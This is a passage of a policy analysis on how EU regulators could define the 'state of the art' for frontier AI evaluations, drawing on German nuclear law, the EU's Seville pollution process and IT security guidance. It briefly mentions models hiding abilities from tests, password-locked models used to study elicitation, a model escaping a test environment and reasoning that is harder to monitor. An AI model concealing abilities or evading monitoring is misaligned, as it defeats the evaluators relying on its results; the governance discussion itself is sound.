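The report's list of contributors includes Marietje Schaake, another of the Code's chairs, as a senior adviser. Daniel Privitera, one of the vice-chairs, advised Bengio while the team planned the report. Four other members of the Scientific Panel reviewed it informally: Markus Anderljung, Miles Brundage, Adam Gleave and Marius Hobbhahn. One of the report's writers works at Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn co-founded. The UK institute supplied nine of the 14 people in the secretariat and is also among the affiliations of Bean and colleagues.

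None of this is improper, and the report lists the names. The field is so small that limiting each expert to one role would leave several bodies without enough expertise. People who move between bodies also bring knowledge with them.

The danger is that a regulator counts the same opinion several times. Suppose three bodies each have a 20% chance of approving a poor evaluation method. If they judge independently, the chance that all three approve it is

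0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

But if all three rely on the same expert, it stays at 20%. The AI Office might see a method praised in the report, recommended by the Panel and used by the UK institute, and conclude that the evidence was overwhelming, when it might have only one group's view repeated in three documents.

Large groups reduce this risk. The report's contributors include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology and doubt many predictions of catastrophe, so Bengio's circle does not write it alone. But Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text, and on a narrow technical question perhaps only two or three contributors know the subject in depth.

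The Office could deal with the overlap by considering where the evidence comes from instead of how many bodies agree. A replication by a university team that used its own data and had no part in the original work would add more than agreement from another committee with many of the same members.

A university team may have ties to AI companies, though. Several members of Desai's team work at Microsoft Research, the lead author did part of the study there as an intern, and one of the Stanford researchers acknowledges support from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. The team still criticised a bias test that AI companies often rely on, and it released data that others can use to check the criticism.

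## How pollution, nuclear and IT security law settle the state of the art

Lawmakers in other fields have required state-of-the-art protection for decades. Under nuclear safety, industrial pollution and IT security law, someone has to find better protective measures, someone has to judge them and someone has to declare the result. Each field divides these tasks differently.

### The Kalkar decision

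In December 1972 German authorities granted the first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the authorities could license a reactor only if the applicant took every precaution necessary in light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. A higher administrative court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology, and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

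In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the law and accepted that an open legal term leaves authorities, and courts if there is a dispute, to work out what the term requires and keep it up to date. The judges thought rigid rules would be worse because they would hold back technical progress and therefore safety. Marburger (1981) recalls in *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem* ("Technical risk as a legal problem") that the judges regarded scientific knowledge as always provisional, since any new experience can correct it.

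The decision distinguishes three levels that a law can demand.

| Level in German law | What an authority has to establish | Closest term in the Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | What most practitioners think | Best practice |
| State of the art | Which advanced measures are necessary and suitable, even if most practitioners have not yet accepted them | State of the art |
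| State of science and technology | Which precautions the latest science requires, even if engineers cannot yet build them | State of the art, on a strict reading |

An authority that applies the generally accepted rules can follow the majority view among practitioners. It may have to consult many of them, but it doesn't have to decide who is right. The rules are slow to include new measures, because most practitioners accept a measure only after it has been in use for some time.

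A law that requires the state of the art avoids this delay, because a measure no longer needs general recognition or proof in practice. But the authority can no longer settle a disagreement by asking what most practitioners think. According to the full judgment, which Taiwan's Judicial Yuan has published in Chinese, authorities and courts have to enter the technicians' disputes and work out what is necessary, suitable and avoidable.

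The "state of science and technology" is an even more demanding standard. If expert reports contradict each other, the authority has to take a position on the scientific question. If a precaution is scientifically necessary but not yet technically feasible, the authority must refuse the licence.

When an authority chooses which experts to follow, it also chooses how much protection the public gets. The article *On crosswords and jigsaw puzzles* points out that some experts are more cautious, while others want fairly strong evidence of a hazard before they recommend action.

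#### How the levels compare with the Code

The Code's two terms resemble the lower two German levels, but best practice in the Code depends on acceptance among the providers, while a generally accepted rule in the German sense depends on acceptance among practitioners in general. A test that every independent evaluator and AI institute used but the providers rejected could therefore be a generally accepted rule without being best practice under the Code.

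The Code's "state of the art" is also broader than the German term. It covers the forefront of research as well as technology, so a strict reader could place it at the highest German level. The level matters when no good enough test exists, for example one that reliably shows whether a model is hiding an ability. Under the strictest German standard, the authority would refuse permission until someone invented the test, but the Code's definition has no such consequence. Eder and colleagues argue that a measure should be technically feasible before it counts as state of the art, which would put the Code's term close to the middle level.

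The AI Act's wording for high-risk systems, the "generally acknowledged state of the art", combines two German levels, so a German lawyer might reasonably ask whether a measure needs general acknowledgement. Lukes (1981), in *Technischer Sachverstand und Rechtsentscheidung* ("Technical expertise and legal decisions"), complained that lawmakers used too many such terms. He noted that a different group of people can end up settling the details under each term, so lawmakers should make clear which group they mean.

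#### How closely judges check

The Constitutional Court left open how far judges should examine an authority's scientific assessment. In a 1985 case about a planned nuclear plant at Wyhl, the Federal Administrative Court held that judges should not replace the executive's assessment of a scientific dispute with their own, according to a legal brief published by the physicians' group IPPNW. So in German nuclear law, scientists and engineers find new precautions, the licensing authority judges them and makes the binding decision, and the courts check whether the authority did so properly.

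The same court described its current practice in ACA-Europe's *Redefining the terms and limits of judicial review* (2026), a questionnaire from the association of Europe's highest administrative courts. Judges must apply technical limits set by law. If there are none, they may rely on a widely recognised guideline, usually one that several respected experts prepared with input from authorities, the public and campaign groups. Without such a guideline, the authority may choose any reasonable scientific approach. The judges then check only for obvious deficiencies, factual errors or improper motives, and do not decide which reasonable approach is best. The court has no technical staff, although it estimates it handles about 75 highly technical disputes a year.

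If EU judges took a similar view, the AI Office would have the most freedom where the field is least settled. There is no widely recognised guideline for testing agents, so the Office could choose a reasonable method and defend it. It would find it harder to depart from the international network's advice on separating the questions used for tuning from those used for scoring, because that advice is closer to a recognised guideline.

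### Best available techniques and the Seville process

The Industrial Emissions Directive requires large installations such as power stations, cement works and waste plants to use "best available techniques". A technique is best if it is the most effective at protecting the environment as a whole, and available if the industry can use it under economically and technically viable conditions.

The EU has determined these techniques through the Seville process since 1997. By 2009 it had produced 33 reference documents, according to Schoenberger (2009), in *Integrated Pollution Prevention and Control in Large Industrial Installations*. A Commission bureau in the Spanish city runs the process, and EU-BRITE's *Science at the heart of EU Policy*, by the bureau itself, describes a separate working group for each industry. The main steps are as follows:

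1. The bureau brings together representatives of the member states, the industry and environmental organisations. The European Commission (2012) set out the detailed rules for this exchange of information.
2. The group agrees on the scope of the review. Plants across Europe then report their emissions, the techniques they use and their operating conditions.
3. The bureau drafts a reference document that compares the techniques and identifies the best available ones. It lists "emerging techniques" separately. If a member disagrees with a conclusion and supports the objection with evidence, the document records a "split view".
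4. A forum of states, industry and environmental groups gives an opinion on the final draft. The member states then vote on the conclusions in a committee.
5. The Commission adopts the conclusions as a binding decision and publishes them in the Official Journal. National authorities use them to set emission limits in each plant's permit, as EU-BRITE explains.

The plants supply most of the evidence, and the working group and the bureau judge it. The Commission declares the result, but only after the governments have voted. This gives the conclusions more legitimacy than a scientific report would have, and a company cannot ignore them.

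#### One review from start to finish

The review for waste treatment shows how long this can take. The technical working group first met on 25–28 November 2013, according to *Kick-off meeting of the Technical Working Group* (2013) by the European IPPC Bureau, as the Seville bureau was then called. EUWID's *News in brief* (2016) reports that the bureau published a first draft in December 2015. The Commission adopted the conclusions in August 2018, almost four years and nine months after the first meeting. Existing plants then had four years to comply.

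Reviews typically take several years, and BDI, the federation of German industry, calls the path to a reference document long and demanding. Time horizons would grow about 270-fold between the waste group's first meeting and the adoption of its conclusions, even at the slower of METR's two growth rates.

Under the 2018 conclusions, a plant that treats waste mechanically, for example by shredding it, should emit no more than 2 to 5 milligrams of dust per cubic metre of exhaust air, or up to 10 if it cannot use a fabric filter. The national authority normally has to set a permit limit that keeps the plant within this range. The operator can use any technique that meets the limit, so it can adopt a better filter without waiting for the next review.

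Environmental groups have criticised how the process chooses techniques, and the European Environmental Bureau, a network of such groups, called for a "forward-looking approach" after the EU revised the directive (EEB (2024)). Data from existing plants cover what companies have already built, so a cleaner process that only one pilot plant uses will have little data behind it. The revised directive also provides for an innovation centre that looks for emerging techniques but does not make them binding, so the centre can follow a promising technique for years before anyone has to use it.

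#### When a new technique is not yet available

A German case from December 2024 shows how a court can treat such a technique. It concerned a ship in Wilhelmshaven harbour that turns liquefied natural gas back into gas. The ship used chlorine to keep marine life from growing in its seawater pipes. An environmental organisation argued that the ship should instead use ultrasound, which produces no emissions.

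The Federal Administrative Court says in its answers to ACA-Europe that ships of this kind usually used chlorine. Ultrasound was new, and nobody had yet installed it on such a ship. The court found a disproportionate risk that ultrasound would not work and concluded that it was not yet an available technique.

A provider could make the same argument about a new evaluation method that nobody has tried on a leading model, but the argument is weaker for a test than for equipment. If ultrasound failed, the ship's pipes might clog, whereas a provider can run a new test alongside its old one. If the new test fails, the provider loses some time and computing power but still has the old results. The AI Office could therefore reasonably expect providers to try promising methods earlier than a court would expect a shipowner to replace its equipment.

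### TeleTrusT's guide to IT security

Data protection law leaves much more to companies. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires appropriate security measures, "taking into account the state of the art", the costs and the risks (quoted in GIT Security, 2019). The regulation does not define the phrase or set up anything like the Seville process.

TeleTrusT, a German industry association, filled part of the gap. It formed a task force in 2015, after Germany's IT Security Act introduced a similar requirement for critical infrastructure, and publishes a guide to state-of-the-art measures such as encryption and multi-factor authentication. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, worked with TeleTrusT on an English edition. ENISA's *What is "state of the art" in IT security?* notes that the laws do not explain the term in detail. ENISA's involvement gave the guide a wider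 audience but no binding force, and TeleTrusT's *State of the art* calls the guide only a "starting point" for identifying what the law requires.

#### How the scoring works

The method uses the three Kalkar levels. In the 2023 edition (Bartels, Barth and colleagues), assessors answer questions about how far experts recognise each technical measure and how well it has proved itself in practice. Each question has three possible answers, and the assessors must justify their choice. The average scores place the measure on a chart with recognition on one axis and proof in practice on the other.

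A measure typically starts at the level of science and research. It becomes state of the art when it enters the market, and a generally accepted rule once it is widespread and standardised. If experts lose confidence in it, for instance because attackers can defeat it, companies should stop using it. The guide therefore allows for measures to be dropped as well as added.

IT security experts rate each contribution to TeleTrusT's guide anonymously on an online platform. A panel then discusses the ratings and accepts or rejects the contribution. It gives reasons for a rejection, and the author can revise the text and resubmit it. TeleTrusT aims to publish a new edition every two years, with smaller changes in between. Euro Security's *TeleTrusT publishes updated guide ‘State of the Art in IT Security’* (2025) reports that the latest edition came out in German, English and Dutch.

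The contributors are not very independent. Of the 34 people named in the 2023 edition, only one has an academic affiliation, and most work for companies that sell security products, advice or testing. Two were at CrowdStrike, which sells software for detecting attacks on computers, and the guide has a chapter on that kind of software. Anonymous rating makes it harder to favour a colleague's text, but it does little about an interest that many raters share.

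The scores also don't show how well a measure works. Bartels and colleagues assume that each measure suits its purpose, and they leave out cost because it depends on the company. This is a serious weakness for AI evaluation. In early 2026 Cybench would probably have scored well because experts knew it and several developers used it, although it was about to become too easy. Experts might eventually have stopped recommending it, but a scoring system for evaluations should directly assess whether a test still separates strong models from weaker ones.

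#### How regulators and courts use it

The law firm note *Recalibrating IT security* (Clyde & Co, 2025) reports that auditors, buyers and supervisory authorities frequently refer to the guide. A company that follows it can show an auditor that it did not invent its own standard, while one that departs from it will probably have to explain why.

Court rulings that rely on the guide are hard to find. In a case about a cyber attack on Bulgaria's tax agency, *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), the Court of Justice instead told national courts to examine an organisation's security measures in concrete terms. The organisation has to prove that its measures were appropriate, although a successful attack does not by itself prove that they were inadequate. An expert report is not always necessary or sufficient to show that the measures were appropriate.

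By the same reasoning, a model's escape from a test environment would not automatically show that the provider's methods fell below the state of the art. The rule on proof would be harder to transfer to AI, because the Bulgarian case was a claim for damages and the GDPR expressly makes organisations responsible for demonstrating compliance. To fine an AI provider, however, the Commission would have to prove the breach.

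Germany has also tried giving industry standards official approval. Operators of critical infrastructure could propose a security standard for their sector, and the Federal Office for Information Security decided whether to accept it. It approved the first one, for water and sanitation, in August 2017. Bartels and colleagues find it unclear which criteria the sector used to choose its measures, or which the office used to approve them. If the AI Office endorsed a method that providers had proposed, it could avoid this criticism by publishing its criteria beforehand and its reasons afterwards.

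### What carries over to AI evaluation

The Kalkar decision gives the AI Office some reassurance that an open term can be lawful even if nobody knows in advance exactly what it requires, and that an authority may take sides in a scientific dispute if it has good reasons. The Office could follow Seville in treating emerging techniques separately and recording split views, so that readers of an evaluation guideline would know which methods were promising but unproven, and which experts disagreed and why. TeleTrusT's guide shows that a private group can keep such guidance fairly current without a new law.

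Four differences limit how far the Office could copy these models.

**The number of companies.** A Seville working group can compare many plants that do similar work. If 200 plants report their emissions and the group bases its conclusions on the best tenth, it can study 20 plants and see whether they succeed because of a technique that others could use. If ten AI providers reported their evaluation methods, the best tenth would be one company. The Office could hardly tell whether that company's method was better or just suited its own models, and everyone would know whose method had become the standard.

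A pollution filter keeps working after its design becomes public, but test questions and jailbreaks often have to stay secret. An evaluation guideline would therefore have to keep some details from the public, and perhaps from rival providers in the working group. Outsiders would then find it harder to check a split view than they do when it concerns dust emissions.

Waste plants run for decades, so a review that takes almost five years can still be useful when it ends. TeleTrusT's two-year cycle would be too slow for many AI benchmarks, but it allows smaller changes between editions, which makes it a better model for evaluation than the full Seville process.

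AI evaluation lacks a stable quantity to measure. Five milligrams of dust per cubic metre means the same in Finland and Portugal, and will mean the same in ten years. Engineers who disagree about filters can settle the question with an instrument that both sides trust. In AI evaluation, the tests are in dispute. If one test finds a dangerous ability and another does not, usually no independent measurement can show which is right. A lower score may also come from a worse test, whereas a plant with a properly calibrated instrument cannot lower its dust reading by measuring less skilfully.

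For some questions, researchers can test elicitation techniques against an ability they know a model has. They train the model to show the ability only when the prompt contains a password, then ask evaluators to bring it out without the password. Suppose the model solves 80% of the tasks with the password. If one technique gets it to 70% without the password and another only to 45%, the first has recovered much more of the ability. A regulator could repeat this comparison with each new generation of models. The results would be less certain than a dust measurement, because an ability that researchers have hidden may be easier or harder to find than one that stays hidden for other reasons.

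## A proposal for a public register of state-of-the-art measures

In their 2026 memo, Eder and colleagues propose a procedure for deciding which measures are state of the art. The AI Office would keep a register of the measures that currently qualify, and anyone could submit evidence for a new one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the memo on 29 April with The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit. Some of the memo's 17 authors had discussed an early version at a workshop in October 2025.

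Eder and colleagues argue that because the Code places the state of the art beyond best practice, something other than providers' acceptance must establish it. They think the wider expert community should do this, including scholars, civil society and independent experts. A company can advance the state of the art like anyone else, but its claim to have done so needs solid support, such as peer review, reproduction by an independent team or a structured survey of expert opinion.

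This is probably the best reading of the Code, but experts disagree with each other, and a community can't formally notify a provider. The memo therefore adds criteria for judging a measure and a procedure for applying them.

### The criteria and the procedure

The authors propose three criteria, which they base on precedents in EU law:

- Availability means that providers can technically adopt the measure. If publishing a method would be dangerous or would make it less effective, partial disclosure can be enough.
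- Proportionality means that the measure is on the "optimal frontier" of effectiveness and burden. When a risk is high or uncertain, the precautionary principle can justify a more demanding measure at greater cost.
- Verifiability means that people other than the providers can check the claims. This requires clear documentation and, for anything tested by experiment, reproducible results.

The procedure has three steps. First, somebody monitors current practice for gaps, such as a new risk that no existing test covers. Researchers, companies or civil society groups then develop measures to fill the gaps and share their evidence with the Office. Finally, the Office assesses each measure against the criteria, with help from the Scientific Panel where necessary, and announces any change to the state of the art.

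Eder and colleagues make five recommendations to the Office for putting this into practice:

1. Issue guidance on how to assess a measure, including how to judge its effectiveness.
2. Create secure channels through which people can submit and share evidence.
3. Formalise the Panel's role, so that it can give scientific opinions on contested or high-impact claims.
4. Regularly collect views from leading researchers, AI institutes and the Network of Evaluators.
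5. Keep a register of state-of-the-art measures, with tiered access so that only some readers see sensitive details.

Two members of the Panel have links to the proposal. Anna Katariina Wisakanto co-wrote the memo. Nicolas Moës, the Panel's vice-chair, did not, but he has led The Future Society. SCAI's April profile *Nicolas MOES* (2025) names him as the society's executive director. The Commission announced the Panel's members only after the memo came out, but applications had closed the previous September, before the workshop.

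The memo recommends a larger role for the Panel, on which Moës and Wisakanto now sit. Their links to the Panel and the Code do not make the proposal wrong, and people who work on the Code are likely to be qualified for the Panel. But if the Office asked the Panel whether to set up the register, both should leave the question to others. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act already requires the Office to manage conflicts of interest among Panel members.

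### An invented dispute over a cyber test

In a hypothetical case, a provider tests its new model on 100 cyber tasks and reports that it solves 20. A university team tests the same model on the same tasks with better tools and a larger token budget, and the model solves 45. The team believes its method should become the state of the art.

#### Who may submit the method

Anyone may submit evidence through the secure channel that the memo recommends, including this team, which would not first have to qualify as an independent external evaluator. So far the Office has mostly gathered this kind of evidence through workshops, and the European Commission has called for experts to join one on embedded evaluations. Workshops suit subjects the Office has already chosen, but they are less useful to a team that has found something the Office was not looking for.

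#### What evidence the team needs

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Treating the results as two independent samples gives the 25-point difference a 95% interval of about 12 to 38 points. With only 40 tasks, the interval would run from about 5 to 45 points, and the Office might reasonably ask for more data.

The number of attempts is a more serious problem. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares developers' published practices with the Code's requirements on elicitation, and mentions biological and chemical test results that count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Suppose the provider allowed one attempt per task and the university team allowed three. If the model had a 20% chance on every attempt at every task, three attempts would be enough for a score of

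1 − (1 − 0.2)³ ≈ 49%

In that case, the better tools might not have raised the score at all. The higher score would still be informative, since an attacker can also try three times, but the lesson would be to allow more attempts. The team should therefore rerun the provider's method with the same number of attempts and the same token budget, and check the transcripts for cheating.

A second team should then reproduce the result, preferably on another company's model. Otherwise the method might work only because it suits this one.

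#### Who judges it

The Office decides. Because the provider disputes the result, this is the kind of contested claim on which the memo would have the Panel give an opinion. The Panel would have to compare costs as well as scores. Suppose it looks at these three methods:

| Method | Tasks solved out of 100 | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's | 20 | €10,000 |
| The university team's | 45 | €60,000 |
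| A third method | 43 | €150,000 |

The third method is not on the frontier, because the team's method finds more and costs less. The other two are both on it, because neither is both more effective and cheaper than the other. The frontier therefore rules out wasteful methods but doesn't identify a single best one, so the Office still has to decide whether finding 25 more tasks is worth €50,000. For a model that could help with serious cyber attacks, it almost certainly is, and the precautionary principle supports the same conclusion.

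#### When it binds other providers

An entry in the register would affect signatories to the Code, though it would not be a law. Under the Code, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, signatories recognise that the Safety and Security chapter is to be interpreted in accordance with the Office's guidance. A signatory that released a model some months after the entry would therefore need a good reason to use the old method. A signatory with a model already on the market might have to update its safety report, because the new method is a material improvement in evaluation.

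As an exception, the Code lets a provider use a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. A company whose model is far too weak to attack anything could therefore keep its cheaper test.

A method might be state of the art before the Office lists it, because Article 55 does not depend on a register. In practice, though, the Office would struggle to fine a company for ignoring a method that the Office had not yet recognised. Each entry should carry a date and a period for adjustment, so that later disputes are not about what everyone should have known at the time.

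#### What a provider can do if it disagrees

A company could submit its own evidence through the same channel, for instance that the university team's tools fail on its model. It could also use a different method. Under the Code, alternative means that achieve equal or better safety outcomes more efficiently should count as advancing the state of the art. If a company found the same 45 tasks for €30,000, its method would deserve its own entry, and the team's method would no longer be on the frontier.

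A provider probably couldn't ask the EU courts to annul an entry that was only guidance. It would normally have to wait for the Commission to take a binding decision against the provider, then argue that the entry was wrong. Few companies would want to challenge an entry that way, so the memo's procedure would be fairer if providers could formally request a review by Panel members who had not written the original opinion.

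### The Office's legal powers

The Act does not expressly empower the Office to declare the state of the art. Under Article 56, quoted in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, the Office is to "encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation" of codes and help assess available standards. That is a weaker task than setting requirements. A register that obliged every provider to use the listed methods would have no clear legal basis and would bypass the procedures for harmonised standards and common specifications.

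The register is much easier to defend as guidance. The Office has to form a view on the state of the art whenever it enforces Article 55, and publishing that view beforehand is fairer. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Safety and Security chapter made a similar request in 2025, asking the Office for continuing guidance on how to comply in light of new developments. Eder and colleagues also describe the Office's final step as assessment and communication, which fits this more modest role.

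The distinction between guidance and obligation could still become unclear. When the European Commission invited companies to sign the Code, it promised that its enforcement against signatories would focus on whether they followed it. If the Office treated every new entry as part of the Code, signatories' duties would grow without the Code being revised. A company that hasn't signed has not agreed to follow the Office's guidance on interpretation, so it might find it easier to contest an entry. The Office could avoid rewarding companies for not signing by basing its reasons on Article 55, which applies whether or not a company has signed.

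### Frozen methods and dangerous details

A list of approved measures can discourage people from looking for better ones. A compliance officer who finds a listed test has little reason to pay for an unlisted one, even if the company's own researchers think the listed test is too easy. Under the Code's definitions, a listed method would also lose its place once all the providers accepted it as the best available, because it would then be best practice rather than state of the art.

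Eder and colleagues would reply that their procedure includes monitoring and that anyone can submit a replacement at any time. This answers the objection only if the Office also removes entries. Removing entries is harder than adding them, because the team behind a new method has good reason to submit it, while nobody has much to gain from proving that an old one has stopped working. The Office could address this by giving each entry an expiry date. A cyber benchmark might lapse after six months unless somebody showed that it still separated strong models from weak ones, and a rule on reporting uncertainty might last for three years.

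Secrecy is a more difficult issue. In the invented dispute, the university team found a way to make a model better at hacking. Publicly describing its tools and prompts would help every provider test its models properly, but it would also show criminals how to get more hacking ability out of a model. The test questions would also need protection.

The memo proposes tiered access and partial disclosure. The public entry might list the number of attempts providers should allow and the types of tools they should give the model. Providers could see the full set-up, but only the Office and a few evaluators would see the tasks. This would probably protect the most dangerous details, but it would weaken the third criterion, verifiability, because only a few people could check the claim. The Office would have to ensure that at least one team with full access had no part in developing the method and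 no tie to a provider.

### The Panel's workload

Under the memo's proposal, the Panel would give opinions only on contested or high-impact claims, and the Office would handle the rest. The Panel's sixty experts would therefore not have to review every new evaluation method, which they could not do alongside their other jobs.

According to the European Commission, the Panel discussed initial work in five areas at its November meeting. Six opinions a year in each area would make 30. If each opinion had a rapporteur and two contributors, there would be 90 assignments a year, or one and a half per member, which is manageable. But the work would not spread evenly. If only ten members knew enough about cyber attacks and three had a conflict of interest, seven people would share that area's 18 assignments.

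Speed is also a problem. If an opinion took six months, METR's time horizons would roughly triple in that time at the latest growth rate, and a set of tasks could be too easy by the time it entered the register.

The Office would probably be the bigger bottleneck, because it would have to read every submission, spot the contested ones and maintain the entries with a staff already small for its enforcement work. It could start with a trial register for cyber evaluations alone. In November the Office invited Panel members to suggest topics for future work, so any of them could propose the trial now.

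### The pull towards best practice

Together, the availability and proportionality criteria could lower the standard to what companies already do. The easiest way to show that a method is available is to point to a provider that uses it, and pointing to several is the easiest way to show that it is proportionate. If the Office relied on that kind of proof, it would again be basing the standard on what providers accept.

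The EU has used the phrase in this weaker sense before. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) quotes the Commission's request for AI standards, which defines the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability that is "accepted as good practice in technology" and does not necessarily include research that is still experimental. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) criticises a draft of that request as vague to the point of circularity, because it is unclear whether standards should follow the state of the art or determine it. The paper also finds it unclear whether the phrase demands the highest level of precaution that current technology allows.

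Eder and colleagues avoid part of this problem because their availability criterion depends on what providers could do. A method that no provider uses can meet the criterion if an outside team has made it work on a current model. The university team's method would qualify as soon as a second team reproduced it, even if every company disliked it.

Proportionality is riskier because a test's cost is easier to measure than its benefit. A company can calculate the cost to the nearest thousand euros, and often only the company has the figures, but nobody can calculate so precisely how much harm the test prevents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that evidence on how well risk management practices work in the real world is still limited. An office that weighed a precise cost against a vague benefit might be too ready to drop the test.

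The proposed counterweight is the precautionary principle, which the Code also contains. It would be stronger if it set the burden of proof. For a high or uncertain risk, the Office could presume that a more revealing method is proportionate unless the provider shows that the cost is excessive.

In February 2026, two months before the memo, some staff from the Office and the Commission's research service published a paper in *Science* on how evaluations can provide meaningful information about risk without excessive burden, according to the Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026). The paper's title refers to the "science and practice" of proportionality, so the Office evidently regards the burden of testing as a research question as well as a legal one.

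### Reactions and rival proposals

Neither the AI Office nor the providers appear to have responded publicly to the memo. The Office has continued to explain its expectations in other ways, including through the Signatory Taskforce, where it meets companies that have signed the Code. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that in July the Office discussed clauses that let a company proceed with a more capable model because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. The Office told the companies to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

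Communicating through the Taskforce is quick, and the Office can speak more freely there than in a formal document. But Eder and colleagues point out that the Taskforce informs only the providers, whereas a register would also guide researchers and evaluators. A university team cannot easily improve on the accepted method without knowing what it is.

Other proposals would rely on different institutions. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) examines licensed expert bodies that would check AI tools against specified requirements. These bodies might apply a standard more consistently than the companies do, but somebody would still have to write the requirements. Their findings would also concern a particular service or decision process, while Article 55 is about models.

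The Oxford group behind the memo has tried a more informal approach to a related problem. For the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Risk Tiers*, it brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to lay the groundwork for a shared scale of risk levels. The register would help a company find out that a model solves 45 of the 100 cyber tasks rather than 20, and the scale would help it decide what to do about that result.

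Martino Lena offers the clearest alternative to a register. She thinks it is too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards when the technology moves so quickly. Under her taxonomy of value judgements, the provider in the invented dispute would have to state how many attempts and tokens it considered enough, and why. The Office could then compare the answers across companies and question the outliers. This would be faster to set up than a register because the Office could begin with documents that companies have already published.

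The taxonomy would cover decisions that a register cannot settle, although it would not establish that 45 was a better estimate than 20. Martino Lena's example of such a decision is OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra even though the company had found the model's reasoning harder to monitor. Better methods could measure how much harder monitoring had become, but they could not determine how much of that loss was acceptable. A register entry that set an acceptable loss would be a political decision in a list of technical ones.
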